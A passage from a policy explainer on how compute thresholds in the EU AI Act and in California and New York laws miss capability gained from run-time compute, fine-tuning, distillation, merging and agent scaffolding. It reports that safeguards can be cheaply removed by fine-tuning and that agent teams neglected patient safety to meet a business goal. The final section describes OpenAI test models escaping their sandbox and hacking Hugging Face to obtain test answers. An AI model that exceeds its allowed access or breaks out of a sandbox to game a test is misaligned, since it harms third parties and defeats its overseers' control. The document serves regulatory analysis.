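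His main caveat is that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and researchers have to work hard to push that point further out. Giving GPT-4 100,000 times its normal compute would probably waste most of it. But companies were pushing that point out quickly. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, and o3's scores were still rising.

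Ord's GovAI report, published seven months later, is milder. He writes that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer thinking, so the most capable models will probably still be those with the largest training runs. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large run-time budgets supports him, though newer models are not always bigger.

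Ord treats inference during training as a separate case. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train it to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeat with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by training its network to predict the moves its own search chose. If language models could improve like this, the added ability would be stored in the parameters, and users would get it without paying for long reasoning.

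The EU's count would include this compute. But the AI Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the EU market, so Ord worries that a company could improve a model greatly through such cycles and use it internally without outsiders knowing. By October 2025, he had seen no sign that any company had made the method work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla's more recent data don't settle whether any has, but they show that running models, the main part of the method, is getting much cheaper. On the median estimate, the cost of running a standard set of tests at a fixed level of performance fell about 73-fold a year.

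### A missing duty

No threshold law in force imposes requirements on a company based on how much compute its model uses at run time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none of them addresses inference. California's SB 53 doesn't either. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first filter but wants further rules for what happens after training. By Ansari's account, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations for a model answering in one pass may take only 10^24 for one with enough run-time compute. Ansari offers no measurement for this. On Ord's rule, making up that difference would take about 700 times the inference compute, which is within the range that some current models can use.

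According to Ord, the code of practice for the EU AI Act requires developers to account for run-time compute when they assess a model's risks. That should prevent the most obvious mistake, testing a model only on quick answers. But these assessments are for models with systemic risk, so they don't cover smaller models that the Commission hasn't designated.

The same difficulty affects the proposals in *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi of the French research institute Inria. It proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Caparelli Piochi would add these requirements to the code of practice, and points out that none of them needs a scientific breakthrough. The poster's leading example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reported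 performance of o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training. That is far below 10^25, so a new testing rule for systemic-risk models would not apply to R1. R1's parameters are also public. Caparelli Piochi accepts that a declared budget means little when anybody can download a model and run it for as long as they like, and suggests disclosure in the model's documentation instead.

The Commission could still designate such a model, and Ord suggests that regulators judge capabilities from tests with a generous run-time budget.

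### Who can afford it?

Perhaps none of this matters much, because run-time compute costs money every time it is used and a few companies own most of it. Ord makes the best arguments for this view. If a model needs 100 times the compute for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it, which limits the harm it could do in its first weeks. A thief who steals the parameters, or a criminal who downloads an open model, still has to pay for the chips. Compute spending is also very unequal. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer of GLM-5.2) combined.

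Companies that sell to millions of people also have a reason to move compute from run time into training, because training a smaller model for longer makes every later request cheaper. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut inference compute tenfold by using 100 times as much compute in training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that such extra training pays off even when users will sample many answers to each question. The law counts the extra training compute, so this commercial incentive raises the legal total relative to the size of the model.

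The cost argument holds for large-scale misuse, such as running a million automated fraudsters, but it is weak when someone wants only one thing done. If a normal answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $100. AISI's hacking runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Its full run against the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, whose pre-training compute was below the EU threshold. Ord similarly argues that an attacker seeking chemical or biological weapons needs high performance on only a few tasks, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough.

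The price of a given ability also falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Across tests, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5 to 10 times a year, far more slowly than Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI expects the decline to slow at some point, since very small models may never be good at long tasks.

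Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training a large model needs many chips in one place, but anyone can spread inference over several data centres and rent it from many companies. Ord expects this to weaken checks on cloud customers and controls on chip exports.

The companies with the most chips don't necessarily train their models above the American threshold, so the concentration of compute in a few companies offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic, one of the largest buyers of compute, can give the Claude models that McCandlish placed below 10^26 operations as much run-time compute as almost anyone could.

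## What happens when a developer builds on an existing model?

Run-time compute improves a model that is already finished. A developer can also train a finished model further or use it to train another one, and the result is called a derivative model. Because the expensive pre-training has already been done, the developer may need very little compute of its own.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines whether a company can use fine-tuning, distillation or enlargement to build a highly capable model while its recorded compute stays below a legal threshold. In enlargement, a developer builds a bigger model around the parameters of a smaller one. The paper doesn't cover merging, in which developers average the parameters of several models. Its figures come from experiments published before 2025, few of which were designed to measure savings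 in compute.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the compute of pre-training or less, and sometimes under 0.01%. Most researchers think that such small amounts adjust a model's general abilities without adding to them, so Pistillo and Villalobos calculated how much more would produce a clear general improvement. In the scaling experiments they used, a model's loss varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a drop of 2%. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the required compute is:

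0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

Researchers rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15% and proposed that regulators count fine-tuning compute toward a model's total only above that share. With a lower cutoff, regulators would have to track a huge number of trivial changes. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The 15% figure applies to general improvement, but a developer can improve particular skills for much less. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques applied after pre-training, including fine-tuning, tools and better prompts. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

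Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and Williams and colleagues report that others can cheaply remove this training while keeping most of the model's abilities. With an open-weight model, the compute needed is negligible next to any legal threshold, and the original developer can't prevent this removal. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data also sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

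### Distillation

In distillation, a student model, usually a smaller one, trains on answers produced by a teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related methods let a developer match the teacher with up to ten times less compute. Microsoft's Orca, for example, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Two related methods reuse agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a new agent that learned from several specialised agents matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and its final performance was 42% better.

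The tenfold figure is probably too high for language models in general. Several of the examples behind it compare the student's size with the teacher's, which doesn't show that the student performs as well. The paper also charts performance against training compute for distilled and ordinary models. In that chart, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold reduction.

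Savings can be far larger on a narrow set of skills. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a high-school mathematics competition the student scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same small model reached only 47%. DeepSeek didn't publish the compute, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens in all, and the student went through them once:

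writing the examples with R1: 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20

training the student: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20

Distillation would take about 1.1 × 10^21 operations in total, which would cost less than $1,000 at the price Clark assumed. Pre-training the Alibaba model on the 18 trillion tokens the company reported for the series took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, over 3,000 times as many. Discarded examples and repeated passes might raise the computation for distillation tenfold, but it would still be well below 1% of that for pre-training.

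The EU's count leaves out most of the compute behind a student model's abilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer need not include the compute used to train the teacher, but must include the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, even answers the developer discards, unless the resulting data are public. In the DeepSeek example, generating the answers adds only 3 × 10^20 operations.

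Pistillo and Villalobos are especially concerned that a company could train a large teacher model, keep it private and sell only the student. The AI Act may not cover the teacher. The Commission counts a model as placed on the EU market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product, but it's unclear whether producing training data for another model qualifies. California's SB 53 handles this case better because its duties don't depend on a release. A large developer must report on the risks of using the teacher internally, but the student needs no transparency report.

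One proposed remedy is to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first would put a tiny model that runs on a phone in the same class as GPT-4 if it had learned from GPT-4's answers. The second depends on the doubtful tenfold figure. Both also require the regulator to know which model produced the training data, but a developer can collect answers from somebody else's chatbot without telling anyone.

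### Enlarging and merging

A developer can build a larger model by copying a trained smaller one into part of it, then training the whole. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Published savings range from 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The 76% saving was on an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. These models were all tiny by current standards, so the savings could be quite different at 10^25 operations.

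Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that a company could get around a threshold by training a small model and then enlarging it, with each step below the threshold but the sum above it. The Commission's guidelines, published later, deal with this by adding the compute used to train any reused parameters to the new model's total. SB 53 also covers this case because it counts compute cumulatively.

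Neither law accounts for the compute that enlargement saves. If enlargement halves the compute needed, a company can use 6 × 10^24 operations in total and get a model as good as one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25. The model stays below the EU threshold even when all of that compute is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore use a threshold of 5 × 10^24 for enlarged models in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings, and thresholds ten times higher in the United States.

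Merging models takes almost no compute. Averaging two versions of a model with 70 billion parameters takes one addition and one division per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which an A100 chip could perform in less than a thousandth of a second. Merging usually combines skills the parent models already have, so a developer is more likely to use it to mix specialities than to surpass the leading models.

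The Commission adds the compute that trained all the merged parameters, but its wording doesn't settle whether pre-training shared by merged models counts once or more than once. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, fine-tunes two copies with 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them. The total is 7 × 10^24 if the shared pre-training counts once and 1.3 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense because the company performed those operations only once. Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition gives developers a reason to design methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

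### The one-third rule

These rules determine how large a derivative model is. A separate rule determines who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third share is the rule of thumb for that. For an original of 2 × 10^25 operations:

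2 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^24

A company that added 7 × 10^24 operations would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk and take on all the duties that brings. At Clark's price, the extra compute would cost nearly $5 million. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's distillation run used about a thousandth of the corresponding limit for the Alibaba model it modified.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold as the limit: 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22, about $23,000 worth of compute, for other general-purpose models. This limit can be much stricter than the usual one. A company that knew Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, could add 1.5 × 10^26 operations, more than the entire American threshold, without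 becoming a provider. If it couldn't estimate the figure, it would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24.

The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat identical modifications differently depending on the model's size. The Commission chose a third because it expected that much training to change the model noticeably, in ways the original provider can't reasonably foresee. By Pistillo and Villalobos's formula, a third more compute lowers loss by about 4%.

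The limit applies only to other companies. Orrick explains that anything the original provider does to its own model counts as further development of the same model, and the guidelines treat work done on its behalf the same way. This should stop a company from handing risky fine-tuning to a subsidiary, a tactic that worries Williams and colleagues. When customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, the Commission considers who controls the parameters, so the original provider may remain responsible.

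The rule leaves a gap just above 10^25. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.15 × 10^25 operations in total, and a single company that trained it would have to notify the Commission. But the first company's model was below the threshold, and the second company added only 28%, so based on compute alone, neither has systemic-risk duties.

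The European Commission could still act when a modifier uses less than a third of the original compute, because that threshold is only an indicator and the underlying test is a significant change. Under that test, someone who removed a powerful model's safeguards might become its provider after using hardly any compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this look unlikely, though, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

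### Responsibility under the American laws

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The original developer would have stayed partly responsible for smaller modifications. It would have had to test how later changes might make its model dangerous and take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm.

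In the text that AGORA reproduces, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative, which is unlikely to have been the intention. The bill also ignored fine-tuning of models that started below its threshold, so a developer could have begun with a model of 9 × 10^25 operations and added 9 × 10^25 more without the bill covering the result.

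SB 53 closes that second gap by counting compute cumulatively, including compute used for modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). This could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, since the new version's total compute is already above 10^26.

The definition of a frontier developer supports a narrower reading. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that uses 10^21 operations to train somebody else's model further hasn't used 10^26. This reading seems more likely, because the wider one would require a student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model and shared it online to publish a transparency report.

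The narrower reading has the strange result that a frontier model can have no frontier developer when the original model is just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the product is a frontier model because its total is 1.1 × 10^26. But neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 operations itself.

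SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must update its report after an outsider modifies the model, even though the developer may not know about the change or who made it. The duty applies when the developer itself makes a version available, so it probably doesn't cover versions that others release.

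New York's RAISE Act originally included a clause covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Five million dollars buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at Clark's price, so the clause would have missed cheap distillation like DeepSeek's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the bill's duties also applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. The clause could have stopped a large company from escaping the law by selling only a distilled model, but a small company distilling a large company's model would have had no duties.

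Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the clause and adopted California's cumulative definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm still advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify frontier models to check whether the act applies to them, so it evidently considers the question unsettled. New York's financial regulator, which will oversee the act, could clarify the point using its broad rulemaking power, which no agency has under California's law.

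The table shows how much compute a company would have to add to another developer's model, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, before the company became responsible for the resulting model.

| Rule | Compute added | Cost at Clark's price |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | more than 5 × 10^25 | $35 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | $21 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, narrower reading | more than 10^26 | $69 million |
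| SB 53 and RAISE Act, wider reading | any amount | almost nothing |

### Should modifiers have duties?

Regulators had good reasons to leave most developers who modify existing models alone. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Most such customers adapt a model to a narrow job, such as answering questions about insurance policies. They may know too little about how the original developer trained it to produce a serious risk assessment, and a regulator with a few dozen staff couldn't read thousands of assessments. Williams and colleagues add that compliance costs burden small companies most, and that verified cases of harm from modified models are scarce, perhaps because it's hard to prove that a modification caused harm.

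One objection to entirely exempting developers who modify existing models is that they could undo the precautions the law required of the original developer, leaving the regulator with nobody to act against. The original developer can't predict every modification. It can monitor customers who fine-tune a closed model through its service and cut off the dangerous ones, but it has no such control over a model whose parameters anyone can download. Victims could still sue under ordinary liability law, but only after the harm, and they would have to prove that a particular modification caused it.

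Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and require original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. If harm continued, governments could directly regulate some developers who modify models the law already covers. These developers would have duties if they knowingly made significant changes to a model's safeguards or had other reasons to think they had raised its risk to an unacceptable level. Using a large amount of compute could be one such reason. Williams and colleagues suggest 10% of the threshold for the original model as a possible starting figure, which would be 10^24 operations in the EU.

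A modifier with duties would register with the regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added enough protection. This fits the danger better than the one-third rule because removing safeguards would count however little compute it took. This approach would work for companies that can be found and fined, but it would do little about an anonymous person who posts an altered model online, and a criminal who alters one for private use won't register.

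The proposal also leaves out many capable models because it applies only when the law already covers the original model. GLM-5.2, which did well in the government hacking tests, is probably one of those left out. A company that removed its refusals and sold the result would have no duties under this proposal, unless GLM-5.2's post-training had pushed its total training compute past 10^25 or the Commission had designated it.

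## What do tools, agent software and teams of agents add that the count leaves out?

Fine-tuning and distillation use at least some training compute. A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its parameters, by writing software around it, known as scaffolding or a harness. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. With scaffolding, it can search the web, run programs and work on a job for hours, and the compute total counted under the law doesn't change.

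### What scaffolding consists of

Most scaffolding runs a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools it may use, such as a command line or a search engine. The model replies with text that names an action, such as running a program's tests. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model, which replies with the next action. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished or the software stops it.

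*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies five main parts of agent software: tools, memory management, planning, subagents and skills. Memory management means choosing what to keep when the record of the work gets too long. Planning usually means a to-do list that the model has to update. Subagents are further copies of a model that work on part of the job, such as checking the result, and report back. Skills are written instructions for common procedures, which the model loads when it needs them.

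Programmers write tools, agent software and the instructions for teams of agents in ordinary code and plain English, which takes no training operations. Running them takes inference compute, which the laws don't count either. Some developers also fine-tune a model to use a particular tool, which does count but, like most fine-tuning, adds very little.

Hu and colleagues measured what each part of an agent's software adds by starting with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line, and adding one part at a time. They tested the models on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must write a complete program from scratch. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1.

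| Part added | Change for Qwen3.7-Max (points) | Change for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the record of earlier work | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Shortening the record probably hurt performance because the model lost details it needed later. General-purpose subagents also lowered both scores, so more scaffolding is not always better.

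### Gains expressed as training compute

The best-known attempt to put such gains on the same scale as the legal thresholds is from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each technique they asked how much more training compute would have given the same improvement:

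compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the technique ÷ training compute used with it

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, although it had a translation tool.

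Most of the techniques had the same effect as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, figures that Williams and colleagues later cited in their work on modified models. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 1.25 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. This would hold only on the tasks that the technique helps with, whereas more pre-training improves a model at almost everything.

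Davidson and colleagues could seldom apply their method to agents. One exception was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-3.5, running in scaffolding that tried many solutions and learned from the failures, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the scaffolding was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute, though it used about 80 times as much inference. Most agent tasks don't allow this comparison, because a bare model can't run a program or open a web page however much compute went into its training.

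The estimates came from other people's published results, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their own technique does well. The estimates also cover only models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train models to reason step by step, which used to be a prompting trick, so the trained model already includes part of the gain that prompting used to add. Experiments that run one model in several kinds of scaffolding are better evidence for current models.

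### One model in different agent software

Some of the differences in these experiments were very large. The table gives several models' lowest and highest scores on the same tasks, with the scaffolding named in brackets.

| Model | Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 30.2% (PI) | 57.1% (OpenHands) | 27.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 11.1% (OpenHands, PI) | 28.6% (openJiuwen) | 17.5 |
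| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2% (OpenHands) | 60.3% (PI) | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.1% (OpenCode) | 79.3% (mini-SWE-agent) | 9.2 |

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different agent software on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. OpenHands gave Claude Opus 5 its best score and GPT-6 Astra its worst, and the two models swapped places depending on the software. GLM-5.3, whose pre-training took less than 10^25 operations, scored 42.9% with its best software. That was higher than Claude Opus 5 scored with three of the five kinds of software it was tested with, though in one case by a single task. The model still mattered a great deal, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did not score above 10% with any of the software.

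Much of the variation came from ordinary software features. PI's command line has no time limit, and 34 runs across two of the study's tests hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending incomplete edit requests. In such cases, good scaffolding lets the model use an ability it already had.

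The SWE-bench Pro figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which argues that a score can't be read as a property of the model unless the scaffolding is described. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a larger effect on a test of general office-style questions. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions varied by 28 points across three scaffolds, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the difference to 14 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on scaffolding, but on these questions the strongest Claude model gained the most.

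The Qwen figures come from an otherwise sceptical study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). Liu and Han noted that most earlier comparisons ran each combination only once, although repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffolding altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run without changes. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across the four models that ran on a larger set of tasks. The clear exceptions involved OpenCode, which trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The 11-point difference for GPT-6 Astra, which amounts to seven tasks, may therefore be partly chance, but the 27-point difference for Claude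 Opus 5 is harder to explain that way.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached a similar result earlier in the year. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks the model can usually complete, by how long those tasks take a skilled person. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the companies' own products did no better than METR's general-purpose scaffolding. Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of resampled results, about what chance would produce.

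Even mini-SWE-agent and METR's loop let a model act, see what happened and try again, so these studies compare one working agent with another and don't show that scaffolding adds little. They suggest that a simple loop, which any competent programmer could write, often provides most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolding helped less with routine software repairs as models improved, but on open-ended projects only the strongest models could make good use of it. Breaking into a network over many steps seems closer to an open-ended project than to a routine repair.

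Scaffolding can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across different scaffolding. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the result ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on another benchmark. A regulator who tests a model in only one kind of scaffolding may therefore badly underestimate it, and can't tell without trying others.

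### Teams of agents

A developer can also have several agents work together, each with its own role. If they all run on the same model, the training count is the same for one agent or nine, but the team can do things that its members can't do alone. Earlier research found that teams exploit unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents, and that attackers can combine two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone.

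Teams can also be less careful than their members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so at least 27 needed treatment:

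(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how many patients to miss. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, who couldn't message one another. All nine ran on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models.

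A second task contradicts the apparent pattern that stronger models make worse teams. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Therefore, neither a test of a single agent nor a test of the team on a different task predicts how a team on the same model will behave.

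Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer agent stuck to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. For the recommender, the same behaviour explained part of the gap with only one of the five models.

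A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models in the sepsis task, but having agents review one another's work made no consistent difference, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Two measures worked best in combination. The manager appointed one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. With all five models, this combination brought the sepsis teams up to the level of a single agent. It also closed most of the gap on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, helped teams that wrote consulting proposals.

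All the models were Claude models, and the researchers designed the two programming tasks to make the goals conflict, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary work. The more general finding, which matters for regulation, is that the same model behaved safely or unsafely depending on how the work was divided, and someone other than the model's developer could have divided it.

### A model and a system in law

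The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system, such as a chatbot or coding agent, combines a model with an interface and other software so that people can use it. The Act's separate rules for systems depend mostly on what people use them for, such as hiring or credit scoring. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model and fall on its provider.

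New agent software therefore never triggers a review. The EU's compute threshold and its one-third rule for modifiers both depend on added training, but better scaffolding adds no training operations and leaves the model unchanged. California's duty to report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model most naturally refers to a change to the model itself.

Caparelli Piochi gives the hypothetical example of a hacking agent built on a model below the threshold. Alone, the model scores below the level that would cause concern. With tools for running code and searching the web, it looks for weak points in a target, tries out attacks and searches for newly published flaws. GLM-5.2's results in the British and American hacking tests make the example plausible. Nobody involved would have systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model.

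A law requiring a review of every new version of agent software would not work either. Popular scaffolding gets more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite, and 35 consecutive releases of one product brought no significant gain. Agents may also begin to rewrite their own software. In *Self-Harness* (2026), researchers kept a model fixed and had it propose changes to its own scaffolding based on test feedback. A workable trigger would have to depend on a large change in what the agent can do, which someone would have to measure.

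### What covered developers must already assess

Defenders of the present laws can reply that a developer above the threshold has to consider how people will use its model, including in agents, and in the EU this is largely true. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice for models with systemic risk, applies to models "and not AI systems". But it also asks providers to consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

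The chapter requires providers to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life, not just a single check before release. Providers may define these points by training compute, time, inference compute or "affordances", which would include newly available tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring full tests to match both the expected use of the model and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Testers can adapt the scaffolding and tools to achieve this, for example. Under these requirements, testing only a bare chatbot would not be enough to show that the model is safe.

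Each provider chooses its own trigger points, though it has to justify them, and none is obliged to retest whenever an outsider releases better agent software. Tests show only what the model can do with the scaffolding available at the time. Davidson and colleagues recommended treating such results as a lower bound and adding safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. METR's results are reassuring because they suggest that a competent tester can get close to a model's real ability without the latest product. Li and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because a tester who had picked PI for Claude Opus 5 would have seen about half of what it could do.

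The code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. That may be enough to cover agents running on the leading closed models, since their providers can also watch for misuse and cut off customers. It doesn't cover agents running on a capable model below the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires less, because a large frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can decide how good the agent software in its tests should be. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the framework must also cover how the developer will revisit and update it. A careful company could use its regular summaries of internal risks to tell the state that new scaffolding had made its agents more dangerous. But it does not have to report anything about an agent that runs on a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if that is its most capable agent.

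## Why did California's law not catch the AI break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's SB 53, the only American law then in force that covered models based on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, had applied for six months. State officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law's list of reportable incidents was too narrow to include it. OpenAI's models may also have fallen below the compute threshold, but outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes its training totals.

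### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It had told them to hack, but not to leave the isolated test environment or attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the attackers, while Bloomberg counted three models.

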